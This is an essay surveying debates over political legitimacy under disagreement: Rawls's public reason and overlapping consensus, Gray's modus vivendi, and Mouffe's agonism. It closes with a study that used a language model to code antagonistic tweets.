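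The restriction covers only constitutional essentials, such as the right to vote, and matters of basic justice, such as how institutions distribute opportunity and income. It binds judges most strictly, but also applies to legislators, other officials and candidates for office. It does not apply to discussion in churches, universities or the media. Rawls says ordinary voters should imagine themselves as legislators, ask what laws they could defend in this way, and hold officials to the same standard. He calls this the duty of civility, which is moral rather than legal because a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech.

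In the 1997 essay he also lets people bring religious or philosophical arguments into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they offer public reasons sufficient to support the same policy. A legislator may cite the parable of the Good Samaritan in favour of a law, but she must also defend it in terms of political values.

Secular arguments have to meet the same condition. Rawls considers a law that makes homosexual relations a crime. A philosopher might defend the law on the secular ground that such relations are degrading, but this argument rests on a contested view of the human good, as a sermon about sin does. For Rawls, the main question is whether the law infringes the civil rights of free and equal citizens. By holding religious and secular arguments to the same standard, he answers the charge that public reason is simply secularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of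 Philosophy's *Public Reason* acknowledges that religious citizens may still bear more of the burden in practice, because everyone can understand some secular considerations while no religious argument is acceptable to all.

### Does the consensus justify anything?

In a 1995 exchange with Rawls in *The Journal of Philosophy*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked whether the overlapping consensus helps to show that the conception of justice is correct, or only that a society governed by that conception would be stable. If it shows only stability, then popular support for the conception is not evidence that it is correct.

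Rawls had already addressed a related worry in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), that his theory was "political" in the wrong way, like a policy that a politician trims until existing groups accept it. Rawls insisted that he first builds a conception of justice from the idea of fair cooperation, without looking at which doctrines people actually hold, and only then asks whether people who hold those doctrines could support it.

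In his reply to Habermas, Rawls distinguished three levels of justification. At the first, political values alone support the conception of justice, though other values might still override it. At the second, each citizen decides whether the conception fits with everything else she believes. The third, public justification, is reached when all reasonable citizens have done this and know that the others have too. The consensus matters at this third level because each citizen learns that the others support the conception on principle.

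This answers Habermas in part. The consensus gives citizens assurance about one another. Garthoff (2012) points out in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus Revisited* that Rawls thinks a society must be stable in order to be just, so for Rawls this assurance bears on justice itself. But the consensus adds little evidence that the principles are right. Only reasonable citizens count towards it, and Rawls already defines them as people who are willing to offer and keep fair terms, so their agreement was likely from the start.

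Habermas also objected that Rawls fixes basic rights before citizens have deliberated, which "demotes the democratic process to an inferior status". Defenders of Rawls answer that he leaves citizens a family of liberal conceptions of justice to argue over, and that no majority should be free to vote away a minority's basic rights. This answer is convincing for the most basic rights, but less so for the exact extent of each right, which reasonable citizens will dispute.

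### How much doctrine does Rawls assume?

The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in 1995 that Rawls had put too much philosophy into a theory that was meant to do without it. His main target was the burdens of judgment, Rawls's account of why careful people of good will often miss the truth through no fault of their own. Some religions teach that the truth is plain to anyone who looks for it with an open heart, and explain unbelief by pride or sin. Their followers may be willing to live with others on fair terms, but they cannot accept the burdens of judgment, so Rawls would have to call them unreasonable. Wenar proposed asking only that citizens offer fair terms and keep to them, whatever they think about why others disagree.

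Rawls denied that his view requires anyone to doubt their faith. A believer can hold that her religion is true and also that intelligent, honest people fail to see it. Defenders also draw a comparison with courts, which exclude hearsay without anyone concluding that judges are indifferent to the truth (*Public Reason*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). These replies address the charge of scepticism, but they do not help the believer who thinks that unbelief is always culpable. On that narrower point, Wenar seems to be right.

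His remedy has a drawback, because the burdens of judgment help explain why it would be wrong to impose one's own doctrine on others. Even as they stand, they may not explain it fully. *Public Reason*, a Pomona College course handout, raises the question of whether a person who accepts them must also behave tolerantly. A missionary could grant that the people he coerces have made an honest mistake, and coerce them anyway to save their souls. In 1987 Rawls conceded that liberals may have to answer such a person directly, by denying that salvation requires anything incompatible with liberty of conscience. That denial is a religious claim, or very close to one. Rawls sensibly wanted liberals to make no more such claims than necessary, but in allowing any he admitted that the political conception is not always freestanding.

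Michael Sandel raised a similar difficulty about slavery in a 1994 review also titled *Political Liberalism*. In the 1850s, Senator Stephen Douglas wanted national politics to take no side on whether slavery was wrong and to let each territory decide. Sandel asks how a political liberal can oppose Douglas without relying on a comprehensive moral view. Rawls can reply that slavery violates reciprocity, since nobody could expect the enslaved to accept it as free and equal citizens. This is a good reply where the public culture already regards everyone as a citizen, but Americans in Douglas's time disagreed about whether the enslaved could be citizens.

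### The asymmetry objection

Rawls asks the state to act on a view of justice but not on contested views of the good life. The asymmetry objection is that people also disagree about justice, apparently for the same reasons, which Rawls calls the burdens of judgment. These affect people's thinking about taxation as much as their thinking about God. According to *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, the objection, if sound, leaves political liberals with either an incoherent theory or an implausibly high bar for legitimate state action.

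The philosopher Jonathan Quong, who has written the best-known reply, rejects the defense that reasonable people agree about justice and offers abortion as a counterexample. Rawls could hardly use that defense either after 1997, when he accepted that reasonable citizens will differ over which conception of justice is the most reasonable.

Quong argues instead that disagreements about justice differ in structure from disagreements about the good life. Reasonable citizens who argue about justice share a commitment to freedom, equality and fair cooperation, but disagree about what follows from it. The losing side can therefore see the decision as a mistaken application of values it holds. People who disagree about the good life often share no such premises. If the state funds monasteries on the grounds that contemplation is the highest human activity, an atheist may reject every premise of the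 argument.

The contrast is real, but it does not fully match the distinction between justice and the good. Two Catholics who disagree about whether a rich person can live well share many premises, while a libertarian who regards redistributive taxation as theft may share very few with a social democrat. Quong can answer the first case by saying that the Catholics' premises are not common to all citizens. In the second, he has to find premises that the two share, or else say that a libertarian who rejects society as a system of fair cooperation is not reasonable in the required sense. Much of the agreement that makes disputes about justice tractable then comes from the definition of "reasonable".

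In Rawls's late position, citizens need to agree only on a family of liberal conceptions of justice. They can disagree about taxes within that family and still accept the vote as legitimate. But this leaves them with less in common than the single shared conception he had first hoped for, and Gray doubts that a modern society can agree even on the family.

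## What does Gray's modus vivendi put in place of consensus?

John Gray argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that liberals have defended toleration for two incompatible reasons. Some hoped that people who were free to argue and experiment would eventually recognise the best way of life. Others wanted terms of peace between people who would go on living differently. Gray thinks liberals should give up the hope of agreement and work on the terms of peace. Rawls thought such a modus vivendi was not enough, but Gray makes it an ideal. People with opposed values need common institutions, he says, but "we do not need common values in order to live together in peace".

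According to a Hoover Institution review, Gray thinks John Locke and John Stuart Mill valued toleration as a means and saw diversity as a stage that free discussion would end. According to Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, Gray finds the other tradition in Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, and more recently in Berlin and Michael Oakeshott. Hobbes denied that there is a highest good for all human beings, and justified the state as an escape from war. Hume described justice as a set of conventions that people keep because everyone benefits from them.

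Hobbes is an awkward predecessor for a theory of toleration. Reviewing Gray's book in *How do you like your liberalism*, Newey (2001) observes that *Leviathan* guarantees no right of free expression and that Hobbes's sovereign decides what counts as religious truth. The political philosopher John Horton reports that Gray has since partly withdrawn the claim that his theory descends from Hobbes, and now thinks he owes more to Spinoza, who defended freedom of thought.

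### Why Gray groups Rawls with Locke

Gray groups Rawls with people who hope for agreement on the best life, even though Rawls thought free citizens would never reach it. Gray's reason concerns rights. Rawls wants citizens to settle what rights people have without settling what makes a life good. Gray replies that rights protect interests, so nobody can say what a right covers without judging which interests matter most.

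*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Bacon, 2010) sets out one of Gray's examples, hate speech. Several European countries restrict racist speech, while American judges regularly strike down such restrictions. Both sides know that the restrictions limit free expression, but they disagree about whether protection from hatred justifies the limit. Their answers depend a good deal on their histories. If every theory of justice has to make such judgements, then each one favours some views of the good over others.

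Gray also doubts that the consensus exists. Almost every group in the United States appeals to liberal principles, but by his count a quarter of Americans supported creationism and other fundamentalist causes, and used the language of rights to advance them. He calls Rawls's theory "anti-political legalism" because it hands fundamental questions to a supreme court.

This last charge is overstated. Rawls left the choice between capitalism and socialism open, as Gray himself notes, and applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and basic justice. The classification is also strained, and Newey and Rossi find it odd. Gray's argument about rights gives good reason to doubt that justice can be independent of every view of the good, but it doesn't show that Rawls was looking for one best life. The political theorist Paul Kelly defends Rawls by arguing that his principles allow different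 countries to rank particular rights differently. Bacon replies on Gray's behalf that people also dispute the principles that set the outer limits on those rankings.

### From value pluralism to peaceful coexistence

Gray adopts Berlin's value pluralism but applies it mainly to ways of life. He uses the term for practices that many people share and pass on across generations, and that often exclude outsiders. He complains that liberals instead treat diversity as if each person chose a private ideal the way they choose a restaurant. One person may have several ways of life. His examples include Quakers, the Taliban, and first- and second-generation immigrants.

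He adds that a single value can conflict with itself. Suppose a state unjustly seized land that other families have since worked for generations. There are reasons of justice both to return the land to the descendants of its first owners and to leave it with the families who have worked it. Even citizens who all accepted the same theory of justice could reasonably disagree about this case.

Gray argues, roughly, that many ways of life are good and some of the good ones are incommensurable, so no regime can claim to rest on the one correct ranking of values. But people who live by different rankings share territory, so he thinks they need institutions that let them deal with one another without first agreeing on a ranking. He counts markets among these institutions because traders can benefit from an exchange even if they despise each other's aims. He adds that markets serve this purpose best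 alongside welfare provision, and that no single kind of market suits every society.

Pluralism alone does not justify seeking peace, because peace is only one value among others, and Gray accepts that justice sometimes outweighs it. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, imagines a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate, or go down fighting, than coexist. Gray replies that a modus vivendi aims to reconcile conflicting goods, not to secure peace as a supreme good. Rossi adds that it depends on the parties having enough in common to want a settlement, and sometimes they will not. Gray therefore does not covertly rank one value above all others, but he also has little to offer the warrior beyond the prospect of resistance.

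Newey goes further and suggests that pluralism adds hardly anything to the argument. Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter to get a fair wind for the Greek fleet or abandon the war. Philosophers use the story to illustrate a clash of values, but one could also describe it as a clash within a single value, loyalty. The practical problem is the same either way. Newey seems right that conflict alone shows that reason sometimes fails to produce political agreement, whether or not values are plural. But he doubts that scepticism about values could replace pluralism as a basis for toleration, because scepticism undermines the beliefs that toleration would protect.

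In *What Comes After Liberalism*, Gardels recounts an old conversation that helps show what such a settlement might look like. Gay people's freedom from discrimination can conflict with a religious school's freedom to hire whom it wishes. Gray prefers a legislative bargain, which the parties can reopen later and which may differ between jurisdictions, to a court ruling that closes the matter by declaring one of these freedoms a fundamental right. His historical model is late medieval Europe, where many overlapping authorities had to negotiate because none could dominate. He concedes that this order included systematic discrimination against minority religions.

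### Legitimate regimes and the universal minimum

If reasonable people can settle conflicts between values in different ways, liberal states are not the only legitimate ones. Gray cites the Ottoman and Habsburg empires as legitimate regimes that were not liberal. Newey gives the example of Castro's Cuba, which provided better basic medical care and schooling to its poorest citizens than the United States did. Gray also defends Singapore's ban on proselytism as a legitimate way for that country to keep the peace. The ban leaves people free to practise their own religion but not to seek converts.

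Not every regime passes. Gray's minimum terms come from what he calls universal evils, meaning conditions that frustrate a basic human need so badly that a worthwhile life becomes impossible. Willems (2012), in *John Grays Theorie des „modus vivendi“*, collects his examples:

- violent death, torture and the threat of genocide
- chronic malnutrition, poverty and avoidable illness
- forced separation from family and friends, and forced emigration
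- persecution and humiliation

Slavery belongs here as well, and Bacon's list from later in the book adds the suppression of minorities and the destruction of the environment.

Gray denies that these evils form a universal morality, since avoiding one may mean risking another. Overthrowing a tyrant may start a civil war, and a strong state that prevents anarchy may then abuse its power. There is no general rule for deciding which risk to take, and societies with different histories may reasonably choose differently.

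This is why Gray regards human rights as conventions. People create them to protect important interests, and can add, revise or drop them as threats change. He does not think that reason discovers a fixed list of rights on which all politics must rest. He calls rights "convenient articles of peace", a phrase from Hobbes. But the evils that rights guard against are not matters of convention. Torture is an evil because of what it does to people, whether or not their society has a rule against it.

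Gray holds that a regime is illegitimate in so far as it can survive only by systematically harming many of these interests (quoted in Cockram 2021, *A counter-enlightenment of the present*). This test is lenient, since a government that tortured a few prisoners out of habit rather than to survive might pass. Newey finds it similarly unclear whether a regime must provide every basic good or only some. If it must provide all of them, many non-liberal regimes fail. If some are enough, it is unclear why protection from torture should always be among them, as Gray wants.

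### Does Gray need value pluralism to be true?

Many ways of life reject value pluralism. Horton argues that this puts Gray in much the same position as liberals who insist on the truth of their principles of justice, because both rest their politics on a contested philosophical theory. Gray has written that conflicts between universal religions are "founded on errors", and that people who fully accepted value pluralism would lose their reason for such rivalries. Bacon argues that this view repeats the Enlightenment project that Gray attacks, because it asks believers to correct their beliefs by reason.

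In the book, Gray replies that a modus vivendi does not aim to convert the world to value pluralism. In a later answer to Horton, he says that many worthwhile lives have rested on illusions, so a believer's life keeps its value even if her religion is false. Bacon responds that people who find value in an illusion do not know that it is one.

The reply in the book is the better of the two, although Bacon thinks it bizarre to ask people to accept a settlement without accepting the truth that motivates it. A theorist may recommend a truce for one reason while the parties keep it for others. But if the parties can do without value pluralism, it is hard to see why the theory of modus vivendi can't. Gray insisted in the same answer to Horton that value pluralism and modus vivendi "cannot be decoupled".

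Horton treats toleration, modus vivendi and value pluralism as separate ideas that often support one another. People need or want to live together despite their conflicts, and they have both practical and principled motives for doing so. Someone may tolerate a neighbour's religion because she dislikes violence, or because she values the neighbour, while still thinking the religion false. Horton's view also fits the ordinary meaning of toleration, putting up with something one objects to. Gray says that people who adopt his ideal will welcome the variety of ways of life, but a person who welcomes a practice has no need to tolerate it.

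Willems groups Richard Bellamy with Horton. These writers defend compromise as the only realistic way to handle lasting disagreement, and take no position on whether values are ultimately plural. Rossi suggests a smaller change: reading pluralism as caution, the view that nobody yet knows how to rank certain values. That is less controversial than Gray's theory, but a confident believer would reject it too.

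### Is the minimum moralism under another name?

Some self-described realists in political theory use "moralism" to mean fixing moral principles first and then applying them to politics. Gray accuses Rawls of something close to this, and Gray's critics make the same charge against his own universal minimum. Matt Sleat, in a 2019 essay that Cockram quotes at length, points out that somebody has to decide which rights to create, revise or drop, and that these are political decisions. The minimum therefore cannot be a neutral test that stands above politics, and it favors some answers to questions that a modus vivendi was supposed to leave open.

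Gray lists religious persecution among the universal evils, yet he accepts Singapore's ban on proselytism. A member of a faith that commands its followers to seek converts could reasonably call the ban persecution. Humiliation raises the same difficulty, because people disagree about what counts as humiliating. Bacon says he does not object to the items on Gray's list, only to the claim that they are universally valid and do not reflect particular interests and values.

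Gray defends the minimum by arguing that it rests on experience, since genocide and torture do much the same thing to people whatever they believe. This argument works well for hunger and physical pain, but less well for persecution and humiliation, where the harm depends partly on what the victim believes. He could limit the minimum to the clear cases, but he would then have less to say against a regime that fed its minorities but despised them.

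Rossi is critical of Gray but rejects the charge of covert moralism. He argues that Gray derives duties from interests that human beings happen to share, whereas morality in the strict sense, which Rossi takes from Kant, consists of duties that hold regardless of anyone's good. This is right about the structure of Gray's theory, but the defence depends on a narrow definition of morality, and the distinction makes no practical difference to a ruler whom the minimum condemns. Horton's answer is more useful. He argues that any plausible response to deep disagreement has to set some limits, so having them does not put Gray in the same position as Rawls. The important questions are where the limits lie and how people draw them.

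Cockram accepts Sleat's objection and tries to read Gray without the minimum. On this reading, a regime is legitimate when the people subject to it find it acceptable, for moral, prudential or other reasons. Cockram expects such regimes to protect at least some of the values a tolerable life requires, because people will not accept intolerable coercion as legitimate. Protecting those values is then a predictable result of legitimacy and no longer a condition of it.

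Cockram's interpretation is hard to reconcile with what Gray wrote. It relies on Gray's remark that rights are conventions, but Gray never says that the evils they guard against are conventional, and he applies his minimal standards to all contemporary regimes. The idea is more interesting as a proposal of its own, but it depends on a doubtful empirical claim. People have put up with terrible treatment when they saw no alternative, and majorities have often accepted it when it was done to others.

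Rossi's own objection is that Gray gives liberalism no special standing. Rossi argues that if a non-liberal regime would also secure peace and basic rights, liberals have no ground for objecting when its supporters try to overthrow a liberal state. That goes a little too far, because an existing settlement that people accept has some value, and overthrowing it usually endangers the peace. But if the non-liberals won power peacefully and still secured peace and basic rights, Gray could say only that the new regime was different, or that it suited the country less well.

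### What later writers require

Gray asks for common institutions and protection from the universal evils. This is more than a ceasefire, which may hold only because one side has the other surrounded. Later defenders of modus vivendi also ask for more than a ceasefire, but not for the same things.

In a 2006 passage that Rossi quotes, Horton says that a settlement must be "in some sense 'acceptable' to the parties", and he excludes terms that one party ruthlessly imposes on another. The parties need not like the terms or share a reason for agreeing to them. People who consent reluctantly and under pressure often still consider themselves bound, as a person may after settling a lawsuit on poor terms. Horton's account describes much of real politics accurately, but it leaves the boundary between pressure and imposition vague, and he does not claim to have settled it.

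David McCabe, in *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), requires a specifically liberal state. He doubts that a deep moral consensus can justify such a state to all its citizens, and defends it as a compromise they can accept though most would prefer something else. Rossi reads him as linking pluralism to liberalism through a strong ideal of personal autonomy. If that is correct, McCabe faces the objection that many traditions do not value autonomy so highly. Horton thinks McCabe also inherits Gray's problem, because he too ties modus vivendi to value pluralism.

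Fabian Wendt, in *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification* (2016), focuses on the reasons for agreeing. He argues that peace has moral value of its own, and so does having laws that can be justified to the people who live under them. Both can give a person moral reasons to compromise, even on laws she considers unjust. She can therefore keep the terms on principle without believing they are right, which weakens Rawls's contrast between a peace that rests on interests and a consensus that rests on morality. Wendt's argument also makes the theory openly moral, which a realist such as Horton may see as a drawback.

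### Gray since The New Leviathans

Gray has become less hopeful about liberalism since 2000. His book of that year, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2000), presented modus vivendi as the next step on a path that Mill began and Berlin continued. *The New Leviathans* (2023) opens by claiming that twenty-first-century states "are becoming Leviathans", according to Freedom Research's *John Gray and the End of Liberalism*. Gray describes Xi Jinping's China as a "high-tech panopticon" and criticises a Western "hyper-liberalism" that would make each person sovereign over their own identity. When an interviewer asked him in October 2023 whether liberal civilisation had passed into history, Gray (2023) said that it had and was "not coming back", but he still hoped that something new might revive parts of it, including "something like the practice of tolerance".

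The pessimism does not refute the earlier theory, which never required a regime to be liberal, but it does make the medieval model look less promising. On Gray's account, medieval authorities bargained because none of them could dominate, and a state that can watch and control everyone within its borders has much less reason to bargain.

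## How does Mouffe's agonism treat political conflict?

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe agrees with Gray that conflicts between ways of life have no rational solution. Gray looks for settlements that calm these conflicts, but Mouffe wants democracies to keep them in the open so that people who lose out under the present order can try to change it. Her position is a form of agonism (from the Greek *agon*, a struggle), the view that political conflict is permanent and that people should engage in it as adversaries who accept each other's right to fight. Schaap (2009), in *Introduction to "Law and Agonistic Politics"*, traces the idea from ancient Greece through Friedrich Nietzsche to Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault, and from them to Mouffe and her contemporaries.

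### What Mouffe takes from Carl Schmitt

Carl Schmitt was a German jurist who attacked parliamentary democracy in the 1920s and joined the Nazi party in 1933. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) treats him as an opponent whom defenders of liberal democracy can learn from. She accepts his claim that politics needs a "we" and a "they".

Schmitt's argument starts from equality. The citizens of a democracy share equally in making its laws. This requires some way of determining who is a citizen, so democratic equality always leaves some people outside. Liberals also believe that all people are equal simply because they are human. But humanity has no outsiders, so Schmitt concluded that it is not a political group and cannot govern itself.

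Mouffe uses this argument against proposals for world citizenship. Cosmopolitan citizens might be able to appeal to an international court when a state violated their rights, but they would not belong to a people that makes its own laws. She fears they would lose their democratic rights while keeping their liberal ones. Her warning about courts without legislatures is fair, but it doesn't show that a self-governing people has to be the size of a nation-state.

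Schmitt held that a democracy needs a homogeneous people, who share a religion, a nationality or some other substance. He thought liberal democracy could not last, because liberalism lets divisions flourish among them. Mouffe calls this a false dilemma. Schmitt assumes that a people either has its unity already or loses it once serious divisions appear. Yet he also fears that pluralism will destroy this unity, which makes sense only if unity depends on politics. If it does, Mouffe reasons, citizens can share a state while they dispute what unites them. The line between "we" and "they" can then run between groups of citizens, and those who are now "they" may later govern.

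Mouffe agrees with Schmitt that liberalism and democracy are in tension, but she thinks the tension does some good. A democracy defines who belongs to the people, and those it leaves out can appeal to human rights to challenge their exclusion, as campaigners for women's suffrage did.

Mouffe also argues more generally, drawing on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, that every collective identity depends on a contrast with something outside it. The contrast may be just a difference, like that between two neighbouring towns. It becomes antagonism, a conflict between enemies who deny each other's legitimacy, when people start to see the other side as a threat to who they are. The argument supports her conclusion that antagonism is always possible, but it is little help in judging how likely antagonism is in any given society.

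### Hegemony, and why a consensus excludes

In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), Mouffe and the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau argued that social arrangements that look like plain facts result from acts of power. They called this "hegemony", a term Mouffe uses for an order of power that has come to look natural but could have been different.

Her main example in 2000 was the free-market consensus of the 1990s. Social democrats such as Tony Blair in Britain and Gerhard Schröder in Germany presented their "third way" as a politics beyond left and right. Mouffe thought they had accepted their opponents' view of markets and property as common sense. This left voters who objected with no respectable party, and right-wing populists were often the only ones attacking the consensus. The later growth of populist parties fits her account about as well as it fits rival explanations, such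 as opposition to immigration.

Mouffe gives several reasons for thinking that every consensus excludes someone. The simplest, in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe 2000, a version of a 1999 essay), is that discussion has to stop somewhere, and whoever stops it chooses one possibility over the others. Taken alone, this is almost trivial, because it shows only that some options are excluded, not that any people are. When a parliament rejects a tax plan, for example, the plan's supporters keep their seats.

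Mouffe's better argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People can follow a common procedure only if they already agree in many of their judgements about how to apply it. They acquire this agreement by taking part in shared practices, which Wittgenstein called forms of life, rather than by reasoning. Procedures for discussion therefore reflect the habits of a particular way of life. For example, a public inquiry may expect witnesses to argue calmly from general principles. A witness whose community settles disputes by telling stories, or by deferring to its elders, may then seem to have offered no reasons at all. The procedure puts this witness at a disadvantage even though nobody has barred them from speaking.

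For these reasons Mouffe describes every consensus as the temporary result of a provisional hegemony. She kept this view in *Agonistics* (Mouffe, 2013), again telling readers to give up the search for a consensus without exclusion. She thinks democrats should ask which forms of power are most compatible with democratic values, rather than try to abolish power, and that nobody should claim to speak for society as a whole.

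### From enemies to adversaries

Mouffe uses "the political" to mean the antagonism that is always possible in human relations, and "politics" to mean the practices and institutions that keep order in spite of it. In her view, the task of democratic politics is to turn antagonism into agonism.

Each side comes to see the other as an adversary rather than an enemy to be destroyed. For Mouffe, an adversary is someone whose ideas we fight but "whose right to defend those ideas we do not put into question". She also calls adversaries "friendly enemies" because they share an allegiance to liberty and equality but want to organise society around different readings of those principles.

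Mouffe calls this limited agreement a conflictual consensus. A neoliberal may take equality to mean that everyone has the same legal rights, while a social democrat thinks it also requires limits on differences in wealth. Both appeal to equality, and neither can prove the other's reading wrong. Mouffe also lists liberal-conservative and radical-democratic readings, and each reading implies a different social order.

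Unlike competitors for the same office, adversaries also want to change the terms on which people compete. They can compromise, and one may even adopt the other's position. Mouffe thinks such a change is more like a conversion than being persuaded by an argument, and she compares it to Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists switch to a new paradigm.

Mouffe gives passion a place in democratic politics. She thinks people become loyal to democracy mainly by taking part in it and identifying with a side, much less by hearing a proof that its institutions are rational. If the parties offer no real choice, people may put the same passion into ethnic or religious identities, where compromise is harder. In *On the Political* (2005), she added that conflict may also turn moral. Left and right can bargain, but people who see politics as a struggle between good and evil have little reason to tolerate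 the other side.

### The charge against Rawls and Habermas

Rawls and Habermas hope that citizens can agree on the basic terms of their common life by reasoning together. Mouffe argues that power produces any such agreement, and that Rawls and Habermas can offer one only by hiding that power.

Mouffe criticizes Rawls's use of the word "reasonable". She thinks that when he calls citizens reasonable, he is indirectly saying that they accept the basic principles of liberalism. She objects that he presents the exclusion of anti-liberals from setting the terms as a requirement of morality, when it is a political choice. She has no objection to the exclusion itself, because she says a state cannot run on two rival principles of legitimacy and has to choose one.

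Mouffe criticizes Habermas's ideal of discussion, in which everyone affected has an equal chance to speak, question the agenda and challenge the rules. Habermas accepts that real discussions fall short of this ideal, but he considers the obstacles practical. Mouffe thinks the ideal is impossible in principle. She argues that a democracy has to decide who belongs to the people, which conflicts with a discussion open to all. She also argues that people cannot communicate without particular forms of life, which the ideal treats as a hindrance.

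Mouffe sometimes makes her opponents sound more naive than they were. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she says that most liberal theorists imagine the many values of a free society as a harmonious whole. That is untrue of Rawls, who took from Berlin the point that no society has room for every value.

The best Rawlsian answer is that Rawls left room for adversaries. Mouffe notes his remark that a consensus would probably form around a class of rival liberal conceptions, but she replies that he still wanted society to move beyond this rivalry. That was a defensible reading of the 1993 book, but not of his position by 1997, when he accepted a family of liberal conceptions. Citizens who argue within this family look much like Mouffe's adversaries.

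Rawls and Mouffe still disagree about the boundary. Rawls can tell anti-liberals that their terms fail his criterion of reciprocity. If Mouffe says only that a state must choose its principle of legitimacy, a theocrat can say the same. She is right that calling a boundary rational can discourage people from questioning it. But a Rawlsian can give reasons for the boundary and still let people challenge it, so her point is more a warning about how people use Rawls's theory than a refutation of it.

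### How she differs from Gray and from other agonists

Mouffe rejects a modus vivendi partly for a reason she shares with Rawls. She thinks people who share only procedures and overlapping interests are too loosely connected to sustain a democracy. In her theory, adversaries need some loyalty to liberty and equality, whereas the parties to Gray's modus vivendi need only a reason to keep the peace.

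Her other reason has more to do with power. A bargain between existing groups largely takes their identities and strength as given, but Mouffe wants politics to be able to change both. She distinguishes acceptable differences from relations of subordination, which "exist but should not exist". Gray can condemn such a relation when it amounts to one of his universal evils. Otherwise, he tends to see it as part of a way of life that others must come to terms with.

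Gray's example of gay employees and religious schools shows how he and Mouffe differ. For Gray, a legislative bargain succeeds if both sides can live with it. For Mouffe, compromises are "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation", and each side may keep campaigning until its own understanding of liberty and equality prevails. Gray also lets the parties reopen their bargain, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. But he values reopening it because circumstances change, while she does so because the present balance of power may be unjust.

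Gray has also used the word "agonistic." Mouffe explains in a note that he applied it in 1995 to rivalry between whole forms of life, while she uses it for conflict within liberal democracy.

She also distances herself from William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, two other leading agonists. Connolly asks opponents to respect each other by admitting that even their deepest commitments are open to dispute. Honig stresses that every settlement leaves a remainder, something it cannot do justice to. Mouffe suspects that both leave open the possibility that politics might one day fit ethics completely. In one way she asks less of citizens than Connolly, because believers can accept an adversary's right to argue without seeing their own faith as open to dispute.

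Some critics think Mouffe took too much from Schmitt. White (2022), in *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, calls the version of agonism that she and Schmitt made popular "imperializing" and prefers a more "tempered" one. He finds the issue more pressing now that so much politics seems stuck in conflict between friends and enemies. Mouffe can answer that she wants to keep opponents from becoming enemies, but a theory that puts the possibility of enmity at the centre of politics needs a good account of what restrains enmity.

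The permanence of conflict does not show that people should welcome it. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, argues that pluralism alone cannot support agonism, which needs further moral commitments. This seems right, and Mouffe clearly has such a commitment. She wants conflict to stay open so that people can challenge their own subordination.

### Does agonism presuppose a consensus?

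Mouffe says that a rational consensus is impossible, but the political adversaries in her theory agree on liberty and equality and on each other's right to take part. Yamamoto (2016), in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Agonism and Deliberation*, concludes that agonists have failed to keep their position separate from the consensus theory they oppose.

Andrew Knops made the best-known form of this objection in 2007 and restates it in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (Knops, 2012). He accuses Mouffe of a performative contradiction because she offers a general account of politics and gives reasons for everyone to accept it, while denying that reasoning could ever bring everyone to agree. Knops also thinks her views about language can be interpreted differently, in a way that fits deliberative democracy. Citizens who keep deliberating could then pursue what he considers her real aims, which are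 challenging domination, respecting diversity and preventing agreements from becoming final too early.

Knops reports that Gürsözlü defends Mouffe's theory as coherent once readers understand what she means by hegemony, whereas Fives agrees that it is incoherent and would reject it altogether. A defence based on hegemony could say that adversaries share principles because earlier political struggles made those principles part of common life, so adversaries need not have reached them by reasoning. Similarly, a child usually learns to lose a game without cheating by playing with others, long before she can justify the rules.

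This is a good answer to the claim that recognition must rest on a *reasoned* consensus. The charge of contradiction is also weaker than it looks, because a person can offer reasons without expecting everyone to accept them. Knops's argument about aims is stronger, because deliberative democrats who treat every agreement as open to revision can give Mouffe much of what she wants. She would still object that they see lasting disagreement as falling short of an ideal, which makes it easier to dismiss people who continue to dissent.

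The political theorist Eva Erman raises a related problem. She argues that two sides cannot really disagree unless they understand each other well enough to know what they disagree about, so conflict already depends on the kind of communication that deliberative democrats study. She is right, but understanding an opponent's claim requires much less than agreeing on common principles. Mouffe can accept that opponents need this understanding, since Wittgenstein's forms of life are supposed to explain it.

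A group that does not accept liberty and equality at all is a harder case for Mouffe. Its members can't be adversaries in her sense, and the example of a child learning a game does not help, because the child is willing to learn the rules and they are not.

### Few institutions

Mouffe asks democracies to provide "channels" for collective passions and to multiply the institutions that lead people to identify with democratic values, but she says little about how to design either. In *Can agonism be institutionalised?*, Lowndes and Paxton (2018) report that one of the main complaints against agonistic democracy is that it doesn't get beyond criticising other theories. They treat this as a problem of democratic design.

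Mouffe makes one fairly definite recommendation, that parties should offer voters clearly different programmes so that an election can change a country's direction. She can also defend her reluctance to say more. In the interview *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe* (Mouffe and Ouziel), she says that she always starts from a specific political situation, and a blueprint for every country would not suit that method.

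Mouffe's principle that politics should offer clear alternatives does not settle which electoral system would best provide them. Proportional representation brings more parties into parliament, but the coalitions that follow may blur their differences. A two-party system can make the choice clearer but leave smaller groups unrepresented. The principle gives equally little guidance to anyone who wants to build an AI system on agonist lines.

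### Counting antagonism on X

Researchers can at least look for the line between adversaries and enemies in what people write. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) turned a version of this distinction into a rule for coding tweets. A tweet contains antagonisation if its author portrays the target as an enemy or threat, or attacks the target with contempt. It contains criticism if its author objects to actions, policies or ideas while treating the opponent as a legitimate participant. For example, a tweet saying that politicians are corrupt and should go is antagonisation, while one saying that the government has made mistakes in its climate policy and should correct them is criticism. A tweet that contains both is coded as antagonisation. An insult that the tweet's author only reports counts as neither.

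The two researchers labelled 1,000 German tweets by hand. They disagreed on about a quarter of them, often over where criticism ends and ridicule begins, and settled these cases by discussion. They then had a language model label more than 17 million tweets from topics that trended in Germany between 2021 and 2023. On the hand-labelled tweets, the model overcounted antagonisation by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the model's raw figure of 34.2 per cent gave an estimate of 32.7 per cent for the whole collection.

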